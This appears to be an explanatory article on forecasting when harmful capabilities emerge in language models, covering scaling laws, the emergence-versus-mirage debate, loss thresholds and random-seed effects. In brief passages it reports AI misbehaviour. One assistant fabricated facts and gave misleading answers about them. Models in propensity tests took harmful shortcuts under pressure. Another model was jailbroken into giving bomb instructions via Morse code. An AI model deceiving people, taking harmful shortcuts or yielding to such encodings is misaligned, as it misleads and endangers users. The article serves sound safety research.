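# Predicting when and where harmful capabilities arise in language models

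## Ganguli's claim and the terms it depends on

Large language models are computer programs that learn from large collections of text to continue the text a user gives them. One model can summarise a contract, write software and answer medical questions, although its developers programmed none of these skills individually. They find out what the model can do by testing it after training. People can use some skills to cause harm, and models also misbehave without anyone asking them to, so developers and regulators want to know about both risks before a release.

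In March 2023 Deep Ganguli, a computer scientist at the AI company Anthropic, said in Quanta Magazine's *The Unpredictable Abilities Emerging From Large AI Models* that researchers "don't know how to tell in which sort of application" a capability for harm will arise, "either smoothly or unpredictably". The article was about emergent abilities, which are absent in smaller models and present in larger ones. Much of its evidence came from BIG-bench, a collection of 204 tasks that researchers had contributed to find the limits of language models. One task was to name a film from a row of emojis. The simplest models produced nonsense, and the most complex one answered *Finding Nemo*. Performance jumped at some threshold of model size on about 5% of the tasks.

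Later in the article, Ganguli said that "to study emergent phenomena, you have to have a case in mind", which limits every method of forecasting. A researcher can plot a skill against model size only after choosing the skill and writing a test for it. The problem persists with newer models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than 100 independent experts, still lists the fact that new capabilities "sometimes emerge unpredictably" among the obstacles to managing risk.

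### Training loss and scale

Developers first train a language model on a large body of text, a stage called pre-training. At each point in the text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). If the token that actually follows had probability $p$, the error is $-\ln p$, which is zero when $p = 1$ and 4.6 when $p = 0.01$. An algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to reduce the error slightly. Training loss is the average of this error over the text. Developers then fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, and use reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones.

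Scale covers three quantities: the number of parameters $N$, the number of training tokens $D$, and the computation $C$ spent on training, which is roughly $6ND$ arithmetic operations. A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts training loss from scale. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that loss falls as a power of each quantity, provided the other two are not holding the model back. For model size they fitted

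$$L(N) = \left(\frac{N_c}{N}\right)^{0.076}$$

with $N_c$ a constant. Doubling the number of parameters multiplies the loss by $2^{-0.076}$, or 0.95, wherever on the curve one starts.

Most later work uses a formula from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), by Hoffmann and colleagues. It is usually called the Chinchilla law, after the model they trained with its help:

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

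Here $E$ is the loss that remains at any scale, the term with $A$ and $\alpha$ is the loss added by having too small a model, and the term with $B$ and $\beta$ is the loss added by having too little data. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) later re-estimated the constants as $E = 1.8172$, $A = 482.01$, $\alpha = 0.3478$, $B = 2085.43$ and $\beta = 0.3658$.

For a model with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion training tokens, the size and data terms are each 0.36, and the loss is 2.53. Increasing both parameters and tokens tenfold takes a hundred times the computation and lowers the loss to 2.13. The typical (geometric mean) probability that the model gives to the correct next token rises from about 8% to about 12%. The improvement is modest, but a developer can estimate it before paying for the larger model.

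The formula has no term for what happens after pre-training. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, improvements since January 2025 have come increasingly from later training and from extra computation when the model is used. A developer who knows only $N$ and $D$ therefore knows less about the finished product than one did in 2022.

### Predictable in general, surprising in particular

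Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues made the argument behind the Quanta remark a year earlier, in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022). They argued that large models have a highly predictable loss but highly unpredictable specifics, and they broke this thesis into four features.

One is smooth general improvement. Loss falls predictably with scale, and performance on many tasks improves with it on average. Sometimes even performance on a single task follows a trend regular enough to extrapolate. The team asked models of increasing size to predict people's film ratings and found that the error shrank steadily. By extrapolating, they estimated that a language model would need 800 trillion parameters to match the best specialised system. That is more than 4,000 times the size of OpenAI's GPT-3, which made the approach impractical for building recommendation systems in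 the near term.

However, specific skills can appear abruptly. Versions of DeepMind's Gopher with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored below 30% on a multiple-choice test of language understanding, where guessing earns 25%, while the version with 280 billion scored 60%. Those sizes are nearly fifty-fold apart, so the score may have risen fairly gradually between them. A family of program-writing models from Google is a clearer example. Doubling the model's size raised the share of generated programs that solved a given problem from 6% to 13%, after very small gains over the previous hundredfold increase.

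A smooth average can hide a jump in a single skill. Ganguli and colleagues compare this with the weather, where seasonal averages are easier to predict than the conditions on a given day because single days vary far more. Training loss is likewise an average over an enormous number of predictions, and any one skill accounts for a tiny fraction of them. Suppose that one token in 100,000 is the answer to a sum, and that the model's probability for the right answer jumps from 1% to 80%. The loss on those tokens drops by 4.4, but the overall loss drops by only 0.00004, which is negligible compared with the 0.40 in the example above. The comparison explains how jumps and a smooth average can coexist, but not why a particular skill jumps, and Ganguli and colleagues wrote that it was unclear when and why jumps happen.

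The remaining two features concern use. Inputs are open-ended, meaning people can type anything, so a skill may stay unknown until somebody asks for it. The makers of the text adventure game *AI Dungeon* fine-tuned GPT-3 for fantasy role-play, but players found that with the right inputs they could make it discuss any subject. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) cites a more worrying case, in which a model consistently gave bomb-building instructions to anyone who asked in Morse code. Researchers discovered this only after the model's release.

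Outputs are also open-ended, even when the question is fixed. When the team told an Anthropic assistant to say something offensive, it listed offences by other AI systems, invented some of the facts, and gave misleading answers when asked whether the examples were correct.

Companies can estimate what a given budget will buy in general performance, which encourages them to invest. But they can't predict specific capabilities, so they deploy the resulting model without knowing much of what it does. Three of the paper's proposals address that gap. Developers should do more red teaming, which means trying to make a model produce harmful output to find its faults, and should publish their techniques. Funders should pay for evaluations that search for unknown capabilities, for instance by trying many prompts, since a fixed set of questions measures only skills that someone has already thought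 of. Researchers should systematically study how common abrupt jumps are, which kinds of task they affect, and whether any leading indicator predicts them. The team's impression was that jumps affect a minority of tasks but are not especially rare, which is consistent with the 5% from BIG-bench.

### Capability, propensity and harm

Ganguli's phrase to Quanta, "capability of harm", combines capability, propensity and harm, which need separate forecasts. A capability is what a model can do when it is well prompted, equipped and motivated, whether or not it does so unasked. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a philosophical version of the same idea, that a system can do whatever it would reliably succeed at if it "tried". A propensity is how readily a model does something in ordinary use. Harm is damage to somebody, and it depends on people and circumstances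 outside the model.

*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference between a capability and a propensity with a model that assigns staff to tasks. The model's great skill at this is a capability. Its tendency to take age or gender into account where it should not, producing unfair or inefficient rosters that it had the skill to avoid, is a propensity. The example can be extended to harm, which occurs once an employer puts the rosters into effect and workers lose shifts or promotions. If a manager checks and corrects every roster, the model has the same capability and propensity, but nobody is worse off.

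The two properties also behave differently in the mathematics. In the standard model of a test, with $\sigma$ an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1, the chance of success on an item is $\sigma(a(\theta - b))$, where $\theta$ is the model's capability, $b$ the difficulty and $a$ the steepness of the curve. More capability never hurts. For a propensity, Romero-Alvarado and colleagues multiply two such curves,

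$$P(\text{success}) = A\,\sigma\big(a(\theta - b_l)\big)\,\sigma\big(a(b_u - \theta)\big)$$

where $\theta$ is now the strength of the tendency and $A$ scales the peak to 1. Success is likely only inside a band between $b_l$ and $b_u$. They illustrate it with a model that has a liking for red and must choose the fuller of two pots. If the red pot holds \$100 and the blue one \$101, a slight preference for red is enough to spoil the choice; if the blue one holds \$200, the model can have a much stronger preference and still choose well. In their experiments, estimates of capability and propensity together predicted behaviour better than either did separately.

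Safety researchers have made this distinction since at least 2023, when Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues called in *Model evaluation for extreme risks* for tests of both a model's dangerous capabilities and its inclination to use them for harm. *PropensityBench* (2025) measures inclination separately by giving a model simulated dangerous tools, putting it under pressure such as a shortage of time, and recording whether it takes the harmful shortcut. Models of similar ability can differ widely in inclination. In *VirtualCrime* (2026), which has models play criminals in a simulated world, two such models had "over-harm" rates of 18.3% and 5.0%. Questioning the models afterwards would have been little help, because two of Anthropic's Claude models both refused at high rates when interrogated, despite having behaved very differently.

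Propensities can also change while capabilities stay the same. Ganguli told Quanta Magazine about a test on which larger models abruptly became more biased. He also described an experiment in which researchers reduced the bias by adding a prompt instruction not to rely on stereotypes. A forecast of that bias from model size alone would have been wrong once the prompt changed.

### Smooth is not the same as predictable

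The two terms in "smoothly or unpredictably" describe different things. Smooth and abrupt describe the shape of a curve of skill against scale or time. Predictable means that someone can forecast the outcome with a stated and tested error. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) illustrates predictability with six imaginary self-driving systems, each of which succeeds on 62.5% of trips. One system's success depends on how winding the road is, so a passenger who knows the route can judge whether to get in. Another's success follows no simple rule based on bends or fog, so a passenger can't plan around it as safely.

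Forecasts of training loss still go wrong, even though loss is about as smooth as anything in the field. Besiroglu and colleagues recovered data for 240 of the original Chinchilla training runs from a published plot, reading each run's loss from the colour of its dot, and found that the published constants fitted the data badly. The fitting program had stopped too early, and rounding an exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28 had inflated the data term by about 13% for a typical dataset. A developer using those constants would have trained on about 70 tokens per parameter, whereas the corrected fit recommends about 20.

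Even a properly fitted curve becomes less reliable the further it is extended beyond its data. In *Skaling*, Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026) fitted the Chinchilla formula to their own runs with fewer than 2.8 billion parameters, then used it to predict three runs with 5.8 to 10.8 billion. The predictions missed by 5.2% on average. Their revised formula, which lets model size and data interact, missed by 0.7%, though on another group's runs the two formulas performed about equally, with errors of 2.5% and 2.3%. In the worked example above, a 5% error would amount to more than a quarter of the gain from a hundredfold increase in computation.

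Single skills are even harder to predict. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) points out that small models can all perform alike on a task that larger ones will manage. If the small models all score at chance level, their scores follow a smooth trend but don't show that larger models will succeed.

| Case | Example | Developer's position before release |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth and foreseen | Training loss of a larger model in a familiar family | Can budget for the result, usually to within a few per cent |
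| Smooth but unnoticed | Racial bias in predicting reoffending, which Ganguli and colleagues saw rise with model size once they tested for it | Could have drawn the curve, but had no reason to choose that test |
| Abrupt but foreseen | An invented case: a model goes from fail to pass on an exam at the size that its rising score had indicated | Knows roughly where the change will come and can prepare |
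| Abrupt and unforeseen | Three-digit addition in GPT-3, almost absent in small versions and 80% accurate in the largest | Finds out by testing the finished model |

Better curve-fitting can help with the abrupt cases, but not with a harm that grows gradually in a use nobody is measuring. Ganguli's point about needing a case in mind matters most for that kind of harm. His remark divides into five questions, and answering one can leave the others open.

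1. Is the jump real? A skill may rise suddenly, or a gradual gain may look sudden because of how the test awards marks.
2. When will a known skill appear? This assumes that somebody has already chosen the skill and can measure it.
3. Where will harm arise? Of the five, this is closest to what Ganguli actually said, and it concerns applications as much as models.
4. How often will a rare harmful answer occur? A fault that turns up once in a million queries will probably escape a test of a thousand, and will occur about a hundred times a day in a service that handles a hundred million.
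5. What new misbehaviour will a model bring? Here the unknown is mostly a propensity, and there may be no test for it because nobody has seen it yet.

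## Whether sudden gains are real

A test score can jump from one model size to the next because the model has changed abruptly, or because the scoring makes a gradual change look abrupt. Researchers have argued over this for years, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness of new abilities as contested. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), by Wei, Tay and colleagues, introduced the usual definition of an emergent ability as one that only larger models have. Scores on such an ability stay near random guessing up to some model size and then rise well above it, so extrapolating from the smaller models' scores does not predict the rise.

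Three-digit addition is the standard example of a sudden gain. Ganguli and colleagues recount that versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters got the sum right less than 1% of the time, while the 13-billion version was right 8% of the time and the 175-billion version 80%. The previous section described two other cases, Gopher's scores on the MMLU test and the success rate of Google's program-writing models. MMLU is a multiple-choice test with four options per question, and it covers 57 topics, including law, history and mathematics. Several of the experiments below use it.

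Experts have drawn the wrong conclusion from flat curves before. GPT-3 did no better than chance at any size on Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suspected the architecture or the training objective, and suggested trying a different kind of model. Wei and colleagues point out that Google's PaLM later beat chance at 540 billion parameters without that change of design. The size at which an ability appears also varies between models. On 14 BIG-bench tasks, a PaLM with 62 billion parameters beat chance while GPT-3 with 175 billion did not, perhaps because PaLM had better training data.

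Estimates of how common jumps are depend on what counts as a jump. Quanta Magazine reported "breakthroughs", meaning rapid and dramatic jumps at some threshold, on about 5% of BIG-bench tasks. Two of Wei's co-authors reviewed 210 BIG-bench tasks by hand and labelled 67 (32%) emergent. They required only that scores stay near chance up to some scale and then rise substantially above it. For 42 of the 67, the rise came with PaLM, which had only three sizes (8, 62 and 540 billion parameters), so a fairly gradual improvement between two of them could have looked like a jump.

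The labellers found no clear trend in the kinds of task that were emergent. Arithmetic and mathematics had a relatively low share of emergent tasks, although some of the earliest examples of emergence came from arithmetic. A developer therefore can't tell from a task's subject whether to expect a jump.

### The mirage argument

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo proposed that many reported jumps in ability come from how the models' answers are scored.

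1. Within a family of models, the average error per token falls smoothly as the number of parameters $N$ grows. This is the scaling law from the previous section. Call the error $\ell(N)$.
2. The probability that the model gives to the correct token is $p_N = e^{-\ell(N)}$, so it rises smoothly too.
3. Many tests award a mark only if a whole answer of $L$ tokens is correct. If errors on different tokens are independent, the chance of a mark is $p_N^L$.
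4. Raising $p_N$ to the power $L$ turns a gradual rise into a curve that lies close to zero for small models and then climbs steeply.
5. A short test can't distinguish a very low score from zero, and researchers have usually tested only a few large models. The graph then looks like a flat line followed by a leap.

With answers of five tokens, the arithmetic works out as follows.

| Chance that each token is right | Chance that all five are right | Average number of wrong tokens |
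|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3% | 2.5 |
| 0.7 | 17% | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 59% | 0.5 |
| 0.98 | 90% | 0.1 |

As the first column rises, the middle column climbs from almost nothing to near mastery, while the last column falls in a straight line. Step 5 matters most for the weakest models. At $p = 0.2$, a model gets a whole answer right about three times in 10,000, so it would score zero on a 100-question test 97% of the time.

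We can use the formula in reverse to estimate GPT-3's accuracy per digit from its addition scores. If we treat a sum as three independent digits, scores of 1%, 8% and 80% correspond to about 22%, 43% and 93% accuracy per digit. This is fast progress, but it is less abrupt than the rise in the scores. For a hypothetical program of 50 tokens, the Google models' rise from 6% to 13% requires accuracy per token to increase only from 94.5% to 96.0%. These figures are rough because real errors are not independent, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge. For instance, a missed carry in an addition problem makes the next digit wrong too.

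Multiple-choice tests need a different explanation, since the answer is a single letter and there is nothing to raise to a power. The model gets the mark if it gives the correct option the highest probability. If that probability rises from 30% to 34% while the strongest rival falls from 36% to 32%, the mark goes from 0 to 1. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) generalises this with an underlying score $z = a\log s + b$ that rises steadily with scale $s$, and a test that records only whether $z$ exceeds some cut-off $\tau$. This mechanism explains a jump on one question more easily than a jump in the average over thousands, which would require many questions to cross their cut-offs at about the same scale.

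Schaeffer and colleagues then tested the argument on four models of the GPT-3 family, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they scored only exact answers, the models showed the familiar jump on answers of four or five digits. When they rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens to add, delete or replace to reach the right answer, the improvement became smooth. They also generated more test questions and found that even the small models got answers exactly right more often than chance.

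"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" used published BIG-bench results for models the researchers couldn't query. More than 92% of the reported emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules, exact match and multiple choice. Google's LaMDA models had shown jumps on several multiple-choice tasks, but these disappeared under the Brier score, which measures the squared gap between the probabilities a model gives and the actual answer. The researchers also produced a sudden jump by changing how they scored a gradual improvement. They trained small networks to reconstruct photographs, a skill that improved steadily with size, and then counted only the images whose error fell below a chosen cutoff. The count jumped as network size increased, like the scores in published graphs for language models.

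Wei and colleagues had considered this explanation a year earlier and thought it incomplete. On three tasks where the model writes out an answer, they tried scores that give partial credit, such as BLEU and ROUGE, which reward overlapping strings of words, and the jumps remained. But in simulations by Schaeffer and colleagues, BLEU and ROUGE also fall sharply when the error per token rises slightly, so these scores don't settle whether the jumps are real.

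A better objection concerns the statistic they used to search BIG-bench for jumps. It divides the total gain by the typical step between neighbouring models (the square root of the median squared step). The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of four models that score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%. The steps are 5, 10 and 70 points, so the typical step is 10 and the statistic is $85/10 = 8.5$. This is too low to count as emergence, even though most people would call the last step a jump. The objection does not affect the 92% figure, which is based on labels that Wei had assigned by hand.

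Schaeffer stated the conclusion more strongly to Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, than in the paper. He said the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric". The paper claims only that some reported emergent abilities appear to be products of the analysis, and it allows that language models may have genuine ones.

### When only a complete answer counts

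Even where the argument holds, the all-or-nothing score may be the right one for judging danger. A program for breaking into a computer is of little use to an attacker if one essential line is wrong, and a model that gets four digits of a five-digit sum right has still given the wrong answer. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) argues that the dispute also depends on whether a score reflects mastery of the task, whatever its mathematical form. Wei and colleagues kept exact match for unscrambling words because credit for part of a word would not measure the skill. Schaeffer and colleagues concede that the best measure may depend on human preferences, and say they knew of no research on whether people's judgements have thresholds.

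The effect is larger for long tasks. Suppose that a task has 100 steps and a single mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 98% of the time completes the task 13% of the time. At 99% the figure is 37%, and at 99.9% it is 90%. Somebody who measures single steps sees a model that was already very good and became slightly better, while somebody who needs the finished product sees a tool that used to fail and now works. (A model that can notice and repair its own mistakes would do better than this at every level.)

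A jump is therefore still a danger even if the mirage argument is correct. The argument does give researchers a way to predict the jump, provided that they have chosen the task, know the correct answer and can measure the probability of each token.

### Thresholds in training loss

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) reports jumps in performance that remain when the scoring method is changed. The team trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, from scratch on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and gave them 12 tests. When they plotted scores against training loss instead of model size, the points for different models fell on the same curve. A small model trained for longer scored about the same as a larger model trained for less time if both had reached the same loss.

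On eight of the tests, scores improved from the beginning. On the other four they stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then started to climb. These four were MMLU, a similar Chinese exam called C-Eval, and a set of mathematical word problems in English and in Chinese. Du and colleagues proposed a new definition on this basis, in which an ability is emergent if it is absent at higher loss and present at lower loss. With the score set to 0 for guessing, $\eta$ as the threshold and $f$ a function that grows as the loss $\mathcal{L}$ falls,

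$$\text{score}(\mathcal{L}) = \begin{cases} f(\mathcal{L}) & \text{if } \mathcal{L} < \eta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

To check for a mirage, Du's team rescored MMLU and C-Eval in two continuous ways. The probability of the correct option stayed flat until the same threshold and then rose. The Brier score, where lower is better, improved before the threshold, but Du's team showed that such an improvement need not involve any knowledge, so it does not necessarily support Schaeffer and colleagues. If each letter is correct a quarter of the time, a model that always gives option A a probability of 100% has a Brier score of 1.5, while a model that always gives every option 25% scores 0.75. Neither model has learned anything about the questions, so only a score below 0.75 counts as progress.

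They applied the same reasoning to the LaMDA tasks on which Schaeffer and colleagues had seen emergence disappear. Assuming that the published Brier scores are averages per option, random guessing would score 0.25 on a task with two options and 0.16 on one with five. Only the largest LaMDA model beat guessing, so the smooth curves had hidden the emergence. That assumption is unconfirmed but reasonable, because the smallest model's score would otherwise be implausibly good.

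Wei and colleagues had seen something similar in the probabilities of individual options. As models grew, the average log-probabilities of correct and incorrect answers moved together until a certain scale, where they separated and accuracy rose substantially. A continuous score can therefore keep improving as models grow without any gain in their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, and a researcher who tracks only the correct answer's probability would miss the separation.

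Du's evidence has weaknesses too. The team ran the continuous scores on only two of the four tests, both multiple-choice exams. The Chinese word problems are a translation of the English ones, so finding the same threshold of 2.2 on all four tests is weaker evidence than four independent matches would be. The curves also bend at the threshold and then climb gradually, with nothing like a leap from 8% to 80%. Wei's definition still applies, because extrapolating from the flat part would fail to predict the ability.

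The figure of 2.2 is also no use to other developers, because loss depends on the training text and on how a developer splits it into tokens. For the same reason, readers can't compare 2.2 with the losses of 2.53 and 2.13 in the previous section's example.

The reason for the threshold remains unclear. Du and colleagues suggest that the four tests show one because they are harder. They note that RACE, a reading comprehension test with a similar multiple-choice format, showed no threshold. Other researchers think the jump on MMLU comes when a model learns to answer in the required format, an explanation that matters for the next experiments.

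### Success and failure by random seed

Wei, Schaeffer and Du drew curves from one model per size, or one training run at a time. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained the same model repeatedly with different random seeds. A seed is the number that fixes a run's random choices, such as the starting weights and the order of the data. They found that on some tasks the runs divide into two groups, one that has learned the skill and one that has not, with few in between. A larger scale changes the odds that a run learns the skill.

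In their main experiment, the team trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to add numbers of up to 35 digits. To make the task learnable, they had the models write the answer backwards and gave them hints about the position of each digit. They then tested whether the models could add 40-digit numbers, which were longer than any in training. They trained 200 models at every size, and at many sizes the scores formed one cluster near failure and another much higher. A shortage of test questions can't explain these results, because each model was tested on 64,000 sums.

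Training one model per size will probably give a result near the most common score, which jumped at a certain width or depth, as in the published curves. The average over all seeds and the share of runs scoring above 20% both rose much more smoothly. In a similar counting task with 250 seeds per size, one seed's scores jumped with scale while another's rose steadily, though both had the same data and settings.

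A made-up example shows how this works. Suppose that a successful run scores 90% and a failed one 5%, and that the chance of success at four increasing sizes is 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%. With $q$ as the chance of success, the average score is

$$90q + 5(1-q),$$

which gives 22%, 39%, 56% and 73%, a straight line. A researcher who trains one model per size never sees that line. About 54% of the time there will be a single clean leap from 5% to 90%, which may fall between any two neighbouring sizes. About 39% of the time some larger model will fail where a smaller one succeeded, and in the remaining 8% of cases all four models will do equally well or equally badly. Real gains in the average can come from better successful runs as well as from better odds, and Zhao and colleagues observed both.

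The best results did improve abruptly with model size. No model with fewer than three layers, or with only one attention head (described below) per layer, did well on the 40-digit sums. As soon as models exceeded those limits, some runs were highly successful, though most still failed. A skill can therefore become possible at a much smaller size than the one at which a typical run shows it.

Zhao and colleagues also checked whether the two groups were an artifact of scoring by exact match. They still found two groups when they replaced exact match with a continuous measure, the loss on the worst token in each answer, averaged over all the sums. They used the worst token because averaging over 40 digits would hide a single error that makes the whole answer wrong.

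To see whether larger models behave the same way, the researchers used Qwen2.5, a family of language models from Alibaba. Training one from scratch 80 times would have cost too much, so they reset a trained model's last attention layer and output layer to random values, then continued training it on mixtures of news text and MMLU questions. They repeated this with 80 different resets for each mixture.

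For the version with 0.5 billion parameters, the outcome depended on the share of MMLU questions:

- With 5%, most models scored close to zero.
- With 10%, they split into a group near zero and a group at 25% or above, the level of guessing.
- With more than 20%, all 80 scored around the level of guessing or better.

The 1.5-billion-parameter version reached that level consistently with 10%. The main text gives 80 resets for this model as well, but an appendix gives 20, so the result for the larger model may come from fewer runs.

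The team then measured the loss on the correct answers, which has no cut-off. The 0.5-billion-parameter models trained with 10% MMLU questions still formed separate groups. Hartigan's dip test put the probability of such a pattern arising from a single group at less than 1 in 1,000. In some settings, the loss revealed groups that accuracy had concealed, because the weakest models all have accuracy near zero. Ordinary training loss formed a single smooth hump across 80 seeds. A scaling law can therefore predict a run's training loss accurately without predicting which group the run will fall into.

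These results count against the idea that continuous scores always make jumps disappear, but they are limited evidence about large models. Resetting part of a trained model is an imperfect substitute for independent training runs because most of the model's knowledge survives the reset. The models that scored near zero did not give valid multiple-choice answers, but they may still have had the capability. A better prompt or a little fine-tuning might have moved some of them into the other group. The addition experiment avoids this problem, but its models were tiny.

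A third experiment bears more directly on behaviour. Zhao and colleagues trained small models to turn statements into questions, using examples that fit two different rules. The correct rule of English moves the main verb's auxiliary to the front, while the other rule moves whichever auxiliary comes first. For "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", the correct rule gives "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" and the other gives "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" On new sentences that distinguish the rules, models with three layers scored around 70%, so they applied neither rule consistently. Most models with six layers scored 100%, but some scored 0%. These larger models applied one rule consistently, and which one depended on the random seed. If the same happens with a rule about when to obey a user, for example, two models trained identically except for the seed could behave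 in opposite ways in situations where the training examples fit either rule.

### Abrupt changes inside the model

Zhao and colleagues studied models at the end of training, whereas *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines them during training. It uses Pythia, a set of open language models with copies saved at 154 points in training, and covers five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds each. In one task, the model sees a sequence of numbers twice, with the last number missing the second time, and has to supply it.

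Some of the smallest models never learned to do this. All ten models with 160 million parameters and all ten with 410 million did, and larger models learned it earlier on average. For any one model, the probability of the correct number stayed very low for a long time and then rose sharply between two neighbouring saved copies. These copies are at most 1,000 steps apart in a run of 143,000, so the change took less than 1% of training. The mirage argument relies on the assumption that the probability of a single token changes smoothly.

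A change in the models' attention caused the jump. Each of a transformer's many attention heads gives every earlier token a weight, which determines how much that token influences the next prediction. The relevant heads spread their weight almost evenly before the jump and put most of it on a few tokens afterwards. One head focused on the previous number and another on what had followed that number the first time round, and the model needs both heads to complete the sequence.

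To test whether these patterns caused the jump, Baherwani and colleagues inserted them into the copy of the model saved just before it, leaving the rest unchanged. Patterns from 16 heads were enough to recover most of the skill. The earlier copy thus already had most of what it needed, but lacked the patterns that direct attention to the right parts of the input. The team found similar behaviour on three further tasks, including one where the model must identify which of two people in a sentence is receiving something.

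Experiments on artificial data suggest why such patterns appear suddenly. Researchers trained a small transformer to predict 16 binary digits, each of which depended on three digits of an earlier row. The loss stayed level for long stretches, then dropped each time the model found the three digits that determined one of the 16. When the researchers nudged its attention towards the correct digits from the start, the model learned smoothly and almost instantly. With rows of 32 digits, it could not learn patterns of medium sparsity in the time available, but it could still learn very sparse and very dense ones.

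If a language model learns thousands of such patterns at different times, it can learn each one abruptly while the training loss, which sums their effects, falls smoothly. Schaeffer and colleagues discussed a related hypothesis, that language consists of many small subtasks which networks learn one by one, and they accepted that some jumps might be genuine and others the result of scoring. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) adds evidence for genuine jumps. It reports simultaneous breaks in several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary use, which a scoring rule with a cut-off could not have produced.

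All of this evidence comes from models far smaller than those that companies now sell. The Pythia tasks are also very simple, and Baherwani and colleagues mostly followed one example at a time. A complicated skill, such as planning a cyberattack, may depend on hundreds of patterns. It could improve gradually as a model learns them, or appear only once the model has learned the last essential one. The experiments don't show which is more common.

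### Forecasting from a single training run

Suppose a developer has trained one model at each of several small sizes and is about to train a large one. The positions above lead to different advice.

If Wei is right, flat scores across current models do not rule out a sudden gain in the next one. A developer should therefore test the finished model on every task where all current models score at chance. In 2022, BIG-bench contained dozens of such tasks, including chess problems and program synthesis.

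Schaeffer's argument is a reason to replace pass marks with the probability $p$ of each correct token, measured on a test large enough to detect rare successes, and to calculate the pass rate from those probabilities. This works best for short answers. If the developer's forecast of $p$ is 1% too low, the forecast for a five-token answer is about 5% too low, which hardly matters. For a task of 100 steps, it is 63% too low. Success on a long task can therefore go from rare to routine while $p$ changes by no more than the margin of error of a good forecast.

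Du's results suggest tracking the loss as well. If an earlier model trained on the same text has passed the loss threshold for a skill, developers can use a scaling law to estimate how large the next model must be to pass it too. If no model has yet shown the skill, they don't know where the threshold is, or whether there is one. Even if scores have been flat so far, the skill might appear at the next model size or never. Later sections consider whether fine-tuned small models or signs inside a network can help predict which will happen.

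Zhao's findings imply that a developer needs to forecast both the chance that a run succeeds and how well a successful run would do, rather than a single expected score. One run per size isn't enough to estimate the chance of success. Even if that chance were 95% for a small model, a single run would still fail one time in twenty. Ten failures out of ten are more informative, but by the same one-in-twenty standard they are still consistent with a chance of success of about 26%. Developers can afford to train several small models, but nobody trains a leading model dozens of times to see how the results vary, so they must extrapolate the odds for the largest size.

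A developer with only one large run can still test saved copies during training. The Pythia results are a reason to do this often, because a skill missing from one copy may be present in the next. Once training is over, the model's group is fixed, and careful testing can identify it. The result applies only to that model, so if the developer trains another with the same recipe and a new seed, the tests have to be repeated.

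## Forecasting when a known skill will appear

A developer who has chosen a skill and written a test for it can make two kinds of forecast. One extrapolates from small models to a larger one that nobody has trained yet. The other follows a single model through training and estimates how soon the skill will appear. Companies already use extrapolation across sizes to plan expensive training runs. Forecasts within a run have so far worked only for small models and very simple skills.

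### From scale to loss to score

The usual method for forecasting across sizes has two steps. The developer first predicts the larger model's loss with a scaling law. They then plot the test scores of existing models against loss, fit a curve, and read off the score at the predicted loss. The curve is usually logistic, an S shape that runs from guessing to a ceiling:

$$\text{score}(L) = b + \frac{a}{1 + e^{k(L - L_0)}}$$

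Here $b$ is the score from guessing, $a$ is the most a model can gain over that score, $L_0$ is the loss at which it has made half of that gain, and $k$ is the steepness of the curve. As *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* points out, the method assumes that average loss is enough to predict performance on every task and that the relationship is logistic.

Errors can grow between the steps, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose $b$ is 25%, $a$ is 70 points, $k$ is 10 and $L_0$ is 2.2. The 1-billion-parameter model in the first section's example had a loss of 2.53, so it would score 27%. The model with a hundred times the computation had a forecast loss of 2.13, so it would score 72%. But if its actual loss were 5% higher, it would score only 54%. Videau and colleagues found an average error of about 5% in loss when they extended the Chinchilla formula beyond its data.

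The second step can also fail by itself. If every existing model has a loss above 2.5, all their scores lie between 25% and 28%, so curves with very different values of $L_0$ fit them about equally well.

### Competition among wrong answers

Even with plenty of data, scores on multiple-choice tests follow scale less closely than loss does. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) looked for where the link weakens. They used twelve tests and five families of open models, none with more than 13 billion parameters. For each question, they measured the correlation between the models' scores and their training computation at every stage in calculating accuracy. The results for ARC Challenge, a science test, were typical.

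1. The calculation starts with the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct answer, out of everything it could write. About 90% of questions had a correlation above 0.75.
2. Converting the logarithm into a probability keeps the models in the same order, so the rank correlation does not change.
3. Dividing by the total probability of the listed options gives the correct option's share. Only 40% of questions now had a correlation above 0.75.
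4. The model gets a mark if the correct option has the largest share. This weakened the correlation further.

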